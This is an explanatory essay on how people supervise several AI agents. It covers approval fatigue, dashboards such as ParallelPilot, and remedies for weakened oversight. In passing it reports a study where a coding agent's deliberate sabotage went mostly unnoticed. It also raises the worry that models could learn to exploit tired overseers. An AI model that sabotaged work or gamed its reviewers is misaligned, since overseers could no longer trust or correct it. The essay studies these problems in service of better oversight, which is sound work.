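Naming someone responsible for safety is not enough. Before the crash, Uber's safety manager had no experience in safety management and was also the head of operations, with a test program to run. After the crash, the company set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager, independent of the development and testing teams.

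The best evidence for settling responsibility in advance comes from hospital shift changes, when one doctor hands patients over to another. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a standard handover at nine hospitals, with a written summary, a list of who had to do each task, and a step in which the receiving doctor repeated the main points. Medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable injuries by 30 percent. The study compared the same hospitals before and after, so other changes may have helped, and it involved no AI. But it measured harm to patients, which few studies of organizational remedies do.

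Since 2016, Britain has required banks to record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. In the regulator's 2020 evaluation, most of the managers surveyed thought the rules had improved behavior. Their opinion is weaker evidence, because people rarely criticize a regulator's rules to the regulator itself.

### Keeping one record, and having someone read it

A shared log records what each system detected and did, what the overseer saw, and who changed which setting, all timed by a single clock. Without one, each supplier in the warehouse could produce records showing that its own product had worked as promised. The shared log would let an investigator see that the notice about the kneeling worker appeared while the supervisor was reading a rebooking that the employer's procedures required her to approve.

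Investigators of the Tempe crash combined data from Uber's software, the tablet, the cameras and the driver's phone, and could reconstruct the crash to fractions of a second. But the camera recordings didn't help prevent it, because nobody was watching them. Uber's later cameras sounded a chime when a driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

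### Matching authority to duty

The people who had to protect the students in Austin could not stop the cars. Shepardson reports that the school district asked Waymo to keep away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the problem was fixed, and Waymo refused. A bus driver who sees a robotaxi pass has no way to halt the next one. Waymo had internal committees that could order a software fix or a recall, and they used those powers, but the district had no seat on either committee. Koopman suggests something like the points system for human drivers, under which repeated violations would automatically take a fleet off the road or out of certain areas.

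After the crash, Uber gave every employee the right to report a concern and ask for testing to stop. The company also put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB judged that these changes "begin to address" the problems it had found. There is little evidence about how well they worked. When the agency published its report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles per hour, where a serious crash was unlikely anyway. Uber did not expect to finish its new safety management system until 2024, and in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora.

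The NTSB also wanted governments to settle some of this before testing began. It asked NHTSA to require safety reports from companies and to evaluate those reports, including the companies' plans for keeping drivers attentive. By 2021 the NTSB had rated NHTSA's responses to both requests unacceptable, according to Koopman.

An employer can apply the same principle without waiting for a regulator. If the warehouse supervisor has to answer for the carts at night, she needs the power to lower their speed limit and to call in a second person when the screens get busy. If her manager wants to keep those decisions, the procedures should name the manager as the person who answers for them, and the manager should be reachable throughout the night shift.

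## Office workers supervising several AI agents

An office worker usually starts her AI agents herself, whereas the warehouse supervisor oversees systems that other people chose and started. She might have one agent drafting a contract, another matching invoices to payments and a third writing code for a monthly report. All three may run on the same general-purpose model, but she has given each a single job, and each pauses now and then for her to make a decision. She wants the work finished, and her employer also expects her to notice errors in it.

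Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied this kind of supervision among its own staff, who have reorganized much of their work around agents.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used personnel records, logs of AI use, output figures for several jobs, staff surveys, calendars, Slack messaging patterns, hiring evaluations and interviews with 17 employees. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, explains how the researchers calculated most of their figures.

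The agents' hours cover only interactive sessions that an employee started directly, plus the hours of any subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task). They include time spent generating text and using tools, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. The employees' hours are the number of staff multiplied by 40 hours a week.

A ratio of six to one therefore means 240 agent hours a week per employee. This could be six agents running through a 40-hour week, fewer than one and a half running day and night, or a single agent that keeps splitting its work among a dozen subagents while the employee sees one window. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one. Both ratios would be lower if staff work more than 40 hours a week, as many probably do. They measure how much the agents run, which is a poor guide to how many a person is supervising at any moment.

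### Agents that spend most of their time waiting

Agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to the Fortune article *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The title comes from one employee's description of the job.

Elapsed time includes nights and meetings, so the 80 percent does not mean that employees were too busy to answer for four-fifths of the working day. If an engineer gives an agent a task at 5 p.m., the agent finishes at 6, and she reads the result at 9 the next morning, the agent has waited for 15 of the 16 hours, or 94 percent, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

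Even when agents were left waiting, it may not have mattered much. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about failures in complex systems, notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A drone that waits for its operator burns fuel and may drift into danger, but a coding agent costs very little while it waits and can't delete anything.

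Suppose an employee needs 6 minutes to check an agent's work and give it the next instruction, and the agent then works for 24 minutes. The fan-out formula gives a fan-out of five (24 / 6 + 1), which is the number of agents the employee can supervise without leaving any idle.

| Agents | Checks she completes per hour | Share of time each agent waits for her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 10 | 20% |
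| 10 | 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 10 | 80% |

The waiting time includes the six minutes she spends on the agent. Beyond five agents, each new one makes the others wait longer and adds nothing to her output, because she is already checking work without a break. She can get more done only by shortening the checks, and at three minutes each she could complete 20 an hour. An employer who treats idle agents as waste is in effect asking for shorter checks, probably without meaning to.

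The agents also do little to help her choose which one to answer first. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared them to children: "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency." A child with a bleeding finger sounds just as urgent. An agent could rank its requests, as refinery engineers rank alarms, but Hochstein points out that it lacks good information about what its supervisor is doing, so it cannot judge whether its question is worth an interruption.

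### More output than anyone could read

Even in nontechnical jobs, reading everything that an employee's agents produce would take half the work week. The researchers took the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates) in interactive sessions, assumed 0.75 words per token, and assumed that people read 250 words a minute. Half a week, or 20 hours, is then 300,000 words, about as long as three novels. Hochstein gives the figures by department:

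| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

These estimates are inflated by intermediate notes and discarded drafts, not all of which need to be read. But they also assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is for ordinary prose, so they understate the time needed for careful reading, such as a lawyer checking a contract. Even so, engineers cannot read most of what their agents write, because a week has only 168 hours. They must rely on automatic tests, summaries or other agents. If an engineer has to answer for all of her agents' work, she will not have seen most of it.

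So far this has not produced visibly worse code. The researchers compared code written by agents with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the code base. Colleagues deleted or reversed the two kinds at similar rates. The comparison is fairly careful, but it only includes problems that somebody found. Engineers were also making 5.1 times as many changes each as in December 2025, so an unchanged error rate would leave about five times as many errors to find.

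### The work of managing agents

Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents, an activity the study calls "meta-work". Examples include an agent that sorts other agents' requests, performance reviews for agents, and monitoring dashboards. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of interactive sessions. Hochstein reports that it was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29 percent.

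The researchers used an automatic classifier to sort 2,000 one-line summaries of chats into the employee's actual work and meta-work, such as planning for other agents, monitoring them or writing instructions for them. With a sample that size, the rise is too large to be chance. A bigger doubt is whether one line is enough to tell the two apart, since a plan for an agent to fix a bug is also part of fixing the bug. The 22 percent is also a share of sessions, so it does not mean that employees spend a fifth of their day on meta-work.

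Some of this work adds to what people have to oversee. An agent that sorts requests can put an urgent one at the bottom, so somebody has to check the order. People are also spending more time in meetings, during which their agents wait or run unwatched. The median employee's meeting time rose by 20 percent in a year, partly because the company grew, and by 16 percent among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

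### How far the figures apply elsewhere

Anthropic studied the use of its own product by its own staff, who know the models better than almost any customer and have strong reasons to use them heavily. The company also tripled in size in a year, which makes it harder to separate the effects of AI from those of growth, though the researchers tried to do so by following the same people before and after they adopted agents. They published totals without the underlying data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

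Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits from reporting large gains in output. It has a less obvious reason to report that its staff can't keep up, which makes that claim more believable. But it also sells features that reduce how often agents ask for permission, and a shortage of human attention gives customers a reason to buy them.

Anthropic's later *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. The sample extends beyond Anthropic itself but includes only its customers. An insurance office that has just bought its first agents should not expect a ratio of six to one, and might have the same trouble with attention at a much lower ratio.

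### The "brain fry" survey

Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, published a survey of 1,488 US workers in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 14 percent reported "brain fry", meaning mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI more than they could cope with. People whose AI tools needed close oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort and 19 percent more information overload. People who used more than three tools reported lower productivity.

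That last finding does not support a rule that nobody should use more than three AI tools, though news stories could easily present it as one. Each person answered the survey only once, so it compared people who use two tools with other people who use five, and the two groups may differ in many other ways.

Suppose there are only two kinds of job. Analysts use two tools and rate their productivity at 8 out of 10. Coordinators deal with six departments, use five tools and rate their productivity at 6, as they would have before AI existed. A chart of these ratings would show productivity falling as the number of tools rises, but taking three tools away from a coordinator would not help her. Low productivity could also lead to more tool use, if people who are falling behind try more tools to catch up.

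People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a tired person may underrate a good week. If there is a limit to how many tools one worker can supervise productively, it would depend on the tools. A transcription program checked once a day is a much smaller burden than an agent that needs an answer every ten minutes. To find a limit, an employer would have to randomly assign similar workers different numbers of the same tools and measure their output over several weeks.

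BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* suggests that AI tools "may be causing the mental exhaustion", which is somewhat more than a single survey can show. It also concludes that how much AI a person uses matters less than how workers, teams, leaders and organizations shape its use. This may well be right, but BCG is a consultancy that sells companies advice on how to shape that use.

In the same survey, workers who used AI to take over routine, repetitive tasks reported less burnout. This is compatible with the result on brain fry, because burnout is lasting emotional exhaustion and brain fry is closer to short-term mental overload. On the same day, an employee could be relieved by one agent that fills in her expense forms and overloaded by another that writes contracts she has to check line by line.

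### Do people approve more as time goes on?

Several groups have looked for approval fatigue by measuring how people's approvals change with experience, which gives better evidence than asking them how tired they feel.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that somebody reviews before they become part of it. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents on public software projects in 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Approvals rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. The change is clearer between the first and last tenths:

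| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, approvals of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' proposals were not getting shorter either. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that the reviewers had a growing backlog.

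Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best. They argue that if reviewers had simply learned that the agents were reliable, approvals would have risen but the depth of inspection would not have fallen. I find this unconvincing, because a reviewer who has good reason to trust an agent should spend less time on its work, just as Moray said that people should look less often at gauges that rarely fail. Better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that all four main agents received updates that year. Even at the end, most reviews did not result in approval.

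Approval rates are much higher when an agent asks about single steps. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to run a command or take a similar action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone is weak evidence about attention, because a perfectly alert user would approve just as many if 97 percent of the commands were safe. It is more informative when compared with the rate for plans. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they evidently still read those. However, a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

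Anthropic also directly measured how often people miss dangers in an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers and told them they were in a coding study, but not which behavior it was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

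These numbers may overstate the problem, because the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that no real harm was possible. The decline within a session could also be partly due to differences in who got that far, since people who click "approve" without reading get through 50 requests sooner than careful people do. To rule this out, the researchers would have to randomize the position of the dangerous request for each tester and make sure that everyone reached it. Anthropic also had an interest in finding that people do this badly, because it published the results to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automatic check.

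Some users gradually come to let agents act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code allowed this in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced in more than 40 percent. Part of the increase may come from the default setting at the time, which required approval for every action unless users changed it. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is a form of supervisory control. Whether this is safer depends on how quickly they notice a bad action and how many other agents they are running.

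### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", starting with approval fatigue. Meanwhile, the agent does the work through which people normally learn to weigh evidence and spot mistakes, so the overseer's skill fades, or never develops if she is new to the job. With less skill, she relies on shortcuts. She may take an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. Finally, developers who treat her approvals as a sign of success may train later models to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries that leave out the difficult parts.

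In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues cite some research for each of these steps and infer that the steps connect. The evidence for the shortcuts is reasonably direct because it comes from experienced developers supervising coding agents. The training loop is a plausible risk, but there is no documented case of an agent learning to exploit a tired overseer.

The argument also combines inattention with loss of skill, which need separate evidence. Inattention can pass after a night's sleep, but lost skill may take months to rebuild, and the overseer may not notice the loss. The studies of Yu's reviewers and Anthropic's testers show falling attention at most, because neither tested whether people could still find the errors if they tried.

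Better evidence on skill comes from other kinds of work. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When those doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced it. The two periods involved different patients, and the clinics had become busier, so the AI may not account for the whole decline. In a randomized experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. Those with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for those without it. This shows that people may fail to gain a skill when they use AI, but not that they lose skills they already have.

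A year before the workforce study, some Anthropic staff also feared losing the deep technical skill they needed to supervise Claude. The company had surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). A security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way" and said it was what a talented but inexperienced engineer might propose. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work, but they were using much weaker models than the ones available now.

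Companies may also end up with fewer people who have that experience. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, while hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to start as juniors. If agents do the simple tasks that juniors used to learn from, an employer that wants good overseers in ten years will have to pay to train them some other way.

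### Remedies, and what they cost

Mitchell and colleagues propose more than 20 remedies, some for developers and some for employers. These are among the more practical:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The overseer records her own answer before seeing the agent's | Following wrong advice |
| The agent finishes a unit of work, then submits all of it for review | Too many requests |
| The employer plants known errors and sees whether the overseer catches them | Inattention that nobody notices |
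| The employer enforces breaks and rotates people between tasks | Fatigue |
| The overseer regularly does the work without AI | Loss of skill |
| Somebody who does not benefit from the output reviews it | A reason to approve |

Few of these proposals have been tested with people who supervise several agents. Claude Code's users reject many plans but hardly any single commands, which indirectly supports reviewing larger units. However, an agent that submits ten steps together may already have taken a harmful one, so Mitchell and colleagues would still require approval before consequential actions.

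Planting errors would let employers measure how often workers catch agents' mistakes, which is mostly missing from this debate. Anthropic's test with the dangerous command was one such experiment, and an employer could run a smaller version permanently. One planted error per person per week would be too few to judge any individual, but a team of 30 would produce about 120 results a month, enough to see whether the catch rate was dropping. The errors must be harmless if someone approves them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse in performance reviews, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, if an employer tracks how long employees spend checking agents' work, an employee can leave the window open while she does something else.

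Most of the remedies also take time away from output. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. A worker under that pressure probably won't write down her own answer before reading the agent's unless her manager accepts that she'll finish less work. That is why Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage careful review. I suspect this is the most important item on their list and the one employers will resist most.

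### Will people adapt, or will better AI make this unnecessary?

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize while its plan is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The reply is fair but limited, because the experienced Claude Code users who interrupt more often do seem to have adapted to some extent.

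Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem, and several of their own remedies are tools. But they doubt that tools will be enough, because a tired person may not read an explanation, and a wrong explanation can make her more confident in a wrong answer. The reading times at Anthropic support this doubt, since a longer log would not help an engineer whose agents already produce 424 hours of text a week.

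The last objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, will not need close oversight. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on human preferences cannot produce it if the people giving approvals have stopped looking closely. They still include leaving routine checks to software among their remedies. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it began making an automatic check the default in Claude Code in place of most permission requests. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. These approvals need the most skill, and users will now get less practice at giving them.

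## A dashboard for parallel coding agents, and what it did not fix

Some Anthropic employees built their own dashboards to keep up with agents that spent most of their time waiting for people. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard of the same name that researchers at Microsoft and Columbia University built, and compares working with and without it. Before designing it, the researchers interviewed 14 experienced programmers in their own research organization, half of them interns, who regularly ran several coding agents at once.

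Eight of the 14 typically had three sessions open, each with one agent doing one job. They estimated that 45 percent of their coding time went to parallel sessions, almost as much as to single ones. They usually started another session because they didn't want to wait for the first.

Once people were busy in one window, they lost track of the others. They most often missed questions and errors, the signals that needed the quickest response, and some learned that an agent had been stuck only when they returned to its session. One person could not remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in the first window.

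### Plan, isolate, log, observe, triage

Long and colleagues sorted the programmers' workarounds into five practices, whose initials spell PILOT.

| Practice | What the programmers did |
|---|---|
| Plan | Split a goal into small jobs and wrote down the relevant files, the constraints and what would count as finished |
| Isolate | Kept agents out of one another's files, often by giving each its own copy of the code |
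| Log | Saved decisions and results in text files, for themselves and for the next session |
| Observe | Arranged their windows so that they could check every session at a glance |
| Triage | Looked for the agent that needed a person now |

Most of this resembles the supervisor's work Sheridan described decades earlier. Isolation is the exception because it matters only when several agents could change the same thing. Eleven of the 14 divided their code and tasks to prevent such overlap. One who had let agents overlap spent longer reconciling their changes than the jobs would have taken one after another.

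People improvised most in observing and triage. Ten people kept all their sessions in view, but the windows became so small that details were easy to miss. They identified stopped agents by looking for an icon that had stopped spinning.

### Three tickets on the dashboard

ParallelPilot runs beside a programmer's usual tools and has three parts: a planning view, a run log and a dashboard. Suppose a developer maintains a small clinic's booking website and has three tickets, which are short written descriptions of jobs:

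1. Let patients cancel appointments online.
2. When somebody cancels, email the next person on the waiting list.
3. Correct the date format on the printed schedule.

She pastes the tickets into the planning view, and a language model checks whether any ticket needs another's result and whether any two may change the same file. Ticket 2 depends on how ticket 1 records a cancellation, so the plan assigns it to the same agent, after ticket 1. Ticket 3 can run alongside ticket 1. A third agent would have nothing to do at first, so she accepts a plan with two.

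She starts each agent in its own window. The run log copies their conversations and keeps three versions of each: the full record, a medium-length account of decisions and progress, and a one-line summary. The summary appears on the dashboard, where each ticket has a card.

| Minute | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Running | Next | Running | Turns to other work |
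| 4 | Needs attention: can patients cancel on the same day? | Next | Running | Opens the agent's window and answers |
| 7 | Running | Next | Completed | Prints a schedule, checks it and confirms |
| 11 | Completed | Next | Done | Skims the summary, confirms and starts ticket 2 |

On the dashboard, "completed" means only that the agent has reported finishing. The ticket moves to "done" when the developer accepts the work.

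### What a card leaves out

A card shows the agent's status, the files it has touched and a line about its latest activity. The developer has to open the longer record or the agent's window to see the code and the reasons for it.

A language model checks the logs for four events: a question, an error, a long silence or a report that the work is finished. If it misses a question, the agent's card stays blue, meaning "running", and the developer has no reason to look. An agent that is working steadily on the wrong approach triggers none of these events.

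The dashboard does little to rank requests. Questions, errors and long silences all produce the same blinking yellow card, with a line of explanation, and finished work produces a green one. If two cards turn yellow together, the developer has to read both to decide which comes first. The planning view can star a ticket that other work depends on, such as ticket 1. The star helps her keep the agents busy, but it does not show which mistake would do the most harm.

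### Sixteen developers, with and without it

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot in August 2026 with 16 developers from the company. All but one described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on each of two small projects, a dating app and a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one and only the usual tools for the other. They used GitHub Copilot as the coding assistant for both. The researchers varied the order and which project went with which setup.

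Each project had six tickets. Two changed the same file, one of the next two depended on the other, and the last two were independent. Nobody had to review code or merge the agents' changes.

| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
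| Effort of tracking agents* | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Switching context instead of making progress* | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help* | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control* | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents* | 3.94 | 4.13 |

*Participants' own ratings, from 1 to 7.

Throughput rose by 63 percent, and people supervised about one more agent at their busiest. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Confidence in steering agents and trust in their output did not improve significantly either.

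The 63 percent includes people who had struggled to finish without the dashboard. Those who finished all six tickets both times took 12.4 minutes with the dashboard and 15.9 without it, a rate about 28 percent higher. That group had at most eight people, so neither figure is a good forecast for an experienced team.

The experiment also cannot show which part of ParallelPilot helped. People whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most also tended to gain most in throughput. Better ratings of monitoring were associated with feeling more efficient, but not measurably with finishing more. With only 16 people, these patterns are only suggestive. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for example by asking about file conflicts. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning to plan, which would need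 no dashboard, especially since only the ParallelPilot sessions began with a video explaining the five practices.

A bigger gap is that the researchers did not measure whether participants could tell good work from bad. They checked that each ticket reported as finished had matching changes in the code, which would not reveal a subtle fault. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. This experiment has the same weakness, though its short sessions may have understated the value of the log, since people can remember 20 minutes of work more easily than a week's.

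### Why knowing more did not mean more control

Suppose the agent on ticket 1 deleted cancelled appointments instead of marking them as cancelled. Its tests passed because they checked only that the appointment left the calendar. The developer knew when the agent had finished, and every card on the dashboard was accurate. But the clinic can no longer see who cancels repeatedly, and ticket 2 now depends on the same mistake. She would have caught it only if she had looked at the database and known that the clinic needs those records.

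Software can often read an agent's state from a log, but judging the agent's work means comparing it with what somebody wanted, which the developer may never have written down. When asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine of the 16 participants reported no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

The dashboard may even have made judgment harder for some participants. Two said that in their usual workflow, checking each session by hand reminded them what its agent was doing. With ParallelPilot they did less of this checking and so lost some of that knowledge. One described "giving up my internal representation" of the project, the mental picture that Bainbridge thought an operator needs before taking over. Another noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of asking follow-up questions.

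The dashboard may still improve control slightly, since 16 people are too few to detect a small effect. Participants were also running more agents, so feeling equally in control of them could count as a modest success. The split in the ratings makes it less likely that participants were just being kind to a tool built by researchers at their own company, since kindness would probably have raised the control scores too.

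Other experiments suggest that the problem goes beyond one dashboard. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who ran tests and inspected agents' output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Jingheng Ye and others in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers missed deliberate sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

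Better access to evidence helps less than one might hope. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six of 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of the participants in those attempts noticed.

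The researchers then designed a display that listed each requirement of a task and each assumption the agent had made, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. They tested it with 12 other people, who judged four finished answers with the new display and four with the old one.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
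| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in correct judgments was only two answers out of 48, too few to show an improvement. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, though it also comes from a small sample. One possible cause is that the display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong.

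### Letting an agent do the coordinating

In ParallelPilot, the programmer answers each agent herself. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project with the same lead author, handed more of the coordination to an agent. Its test case was organizing a university seminar, which involves weeks of invitations, reminders and conflicting dates.

The agent tracks who has replied and which dates are free. It proposes the next step, shows which written policy the step follows and drafts the emails. If a speaker makes a request that no policy covers, such as presenting by video, the agent stops and asks the organizer. Her answer becomes a new policy, so she does not have to decide the same question twice.

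Ten people practiced with simulated speakers on two consecutive days. Their comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it send emails without approval rose from about 3 to 4.3, but hardly changed for emails that asked a speaker to clarify something. Those emails require the agent to identify what information it is missing, which is hard to write into a policy in advance.

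Two organizers then used the system for 4 to 12 days at a time to arrange two real seminar series and a workshop panel, and they kept the right to approve every action. Both found it useful, though the study did not compare it with another way of working. One participant planned to spend less time checking individual replies on the second day, but growing comfort does not show that people caught the agent's mistakes.

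That makes it very important for the agent to recognize unusual requests. In a separate test on 100 scenarios, it correctly decided whether to involve the organizer 93 percent of the time. The other 7 percent would include both needless questions and failures to ask. DoubleAgents also used a single agent to deal with many people, so it shows how someone might delegate coordination but provides little evidence about supervising several agents.

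### Showing less until the overseer asks

Other designs start with a summary that the overseer can expand for more detail. *AgentGUI* (2026) offers four views of an agent's work, from the time spent on each task to a complete technical log. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) adds a hierarchy of goals and a way to resolve conflicts among collaborating agents.

*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that fits 36 projects on a laptop screen, one row each. An agent that finishes a task files a "receipt" linked to supporting files, and the software compares the receipt with a checklist that a different agent drafted. If a set of 30 test runs makes up 30 percent of a project, completing six more runs moves the progress bar by six points. The bar is dark where receipts support it and lighter where it rests on an agent's earlier estimate.

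The checklist keeps a project from looking finished when only its parts are. One hardware project was listed as 25 percent complete even though all 30 checks of its components had passed, because nobody had put the components together. But the software can confirm only that a file exists and has not changed since the agent filed the receipt, so a file full of wrong results would pass. About 30 people in the researchers' laboratory use the tool, but the researchers have not yet compared it with an ordinary project table.

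### Sending fewer reviews to a busy person

None of these displays adjusts to how busy the overseer is at a given moment. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes changing what reaches her according to how busy she probably is. Its example is a submarine technician who handles combat systems and would also watch a cybersecurity display for nearly 1,000 networked devices.

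The system would not measure the technician's load directly. It would estimate the load in the control room from data the submarine already records, so nobody would have to wear a sensor. More than 15 tracked contacts, an open torpedo tube or three maneuvers within an hour would each count as high load. An AI system would analyze each security alert, and the software would then choose one of four treatments:

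- handle it automatically and log it;
- ask the technician to check the riskiest step of the AI's reasoning;
- ask for a review of the whole chain of reasoning;
- send it to a team on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

As the load rises, fewer low-value alerts reach the technician. But an attack may do the most damage at the busiest moment, so Conklin and colleagues estimate exposure to attack separately. During torpedo evasion with no outside connection, load is high but exposure is low, so minor alerts can wait. The system should show more alerts during a routine communications window, when load is low but exposure is high.

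Conklin and colleagues also want the system to keep every alert it handles for later audit, and to send some to the technician at intervals regardless, so that she doesn't start approving everything automatically. These precautions are sensible, but the design is a proposal with no results from human users. They acknowledge that the thresholds need calibration and that their central claim may be false, since a ship's surroundings may not predict how well people review alerts. Because the estimate covers the whole room, it also can't account for one technician having slept badly.

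In an office, similar software could hold back minor questions while an employee is in a meeting or already has five agents waiting. It should not hold back a request to delete customer records just because her calendar is full. If nobody is free to review such a request, the agent should wait.

### What one display of several systems needs

The warehouse supervisor from the first section has a harder job than ParallelPilot's users, because her four systems do different things and come from different suppliers. She missed the notice about the kneeling worker while she was reading a rebooking. One screen for all four systems might have shown this:

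| State | Request or activity | Connected to | Evidence to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs you now | Possible person in an aisle, 55% sure | Carts, still at full speed | Live picture and the carts' 60% threshold |
| Needs you within ten minutes | Battery getting warm | Carts due at that rack | Temperature over the past hour |
| Can wait | Rebooking to approve | None | Old and new delivery times |
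| Working, last contact two seconds ago | Carts moving goods | Cameras and battery detector | Map of their routes |

The first column uses the same states for every system. If "ready" means "waiting for work" in one product and "finished" in another, the supervisor has to translate before she can compare them. The states should distinguish work that a system has reported as finished from work that a person has accepted. They should also include "no recent information", so that a system that has stopped reporting does not still appear healthy.

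The display also has to show dependencies both during planning and while the systems run. ParallelPilot's planning view could show the clinic's developer that ticket 2 needed the result of ticket 1. If she later finds the deleted appointments, the display should use the same link to mark ticket 2 as suspect. In the warehouse, an uncertain camera reading becomes an emergency because of its link to the carts.

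Requests need a common ranking based on possible harm and the time left to prevent it, like the one refineries use for alarms. The supervisor's employer has to set both this ranking and the limit on alerts. A warning that someone may be in an aisle should come before any request about a parcel, and saving an agent's time should count only when nothing more serious is waiting.

Finally, each request should give the overseer quick access to evidence that could prove the system wrong, not just a link to the agent's own summary. For the clinic's cancellation ticket, the display could show a booking in the database before and after a test cancellation. It should also list the agent's assumptions and any information it could not find, and label each check mark with who or what did the checking. The overseer still needs time to examine this evidence, so the employer has to limit how many systems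 she supervises.

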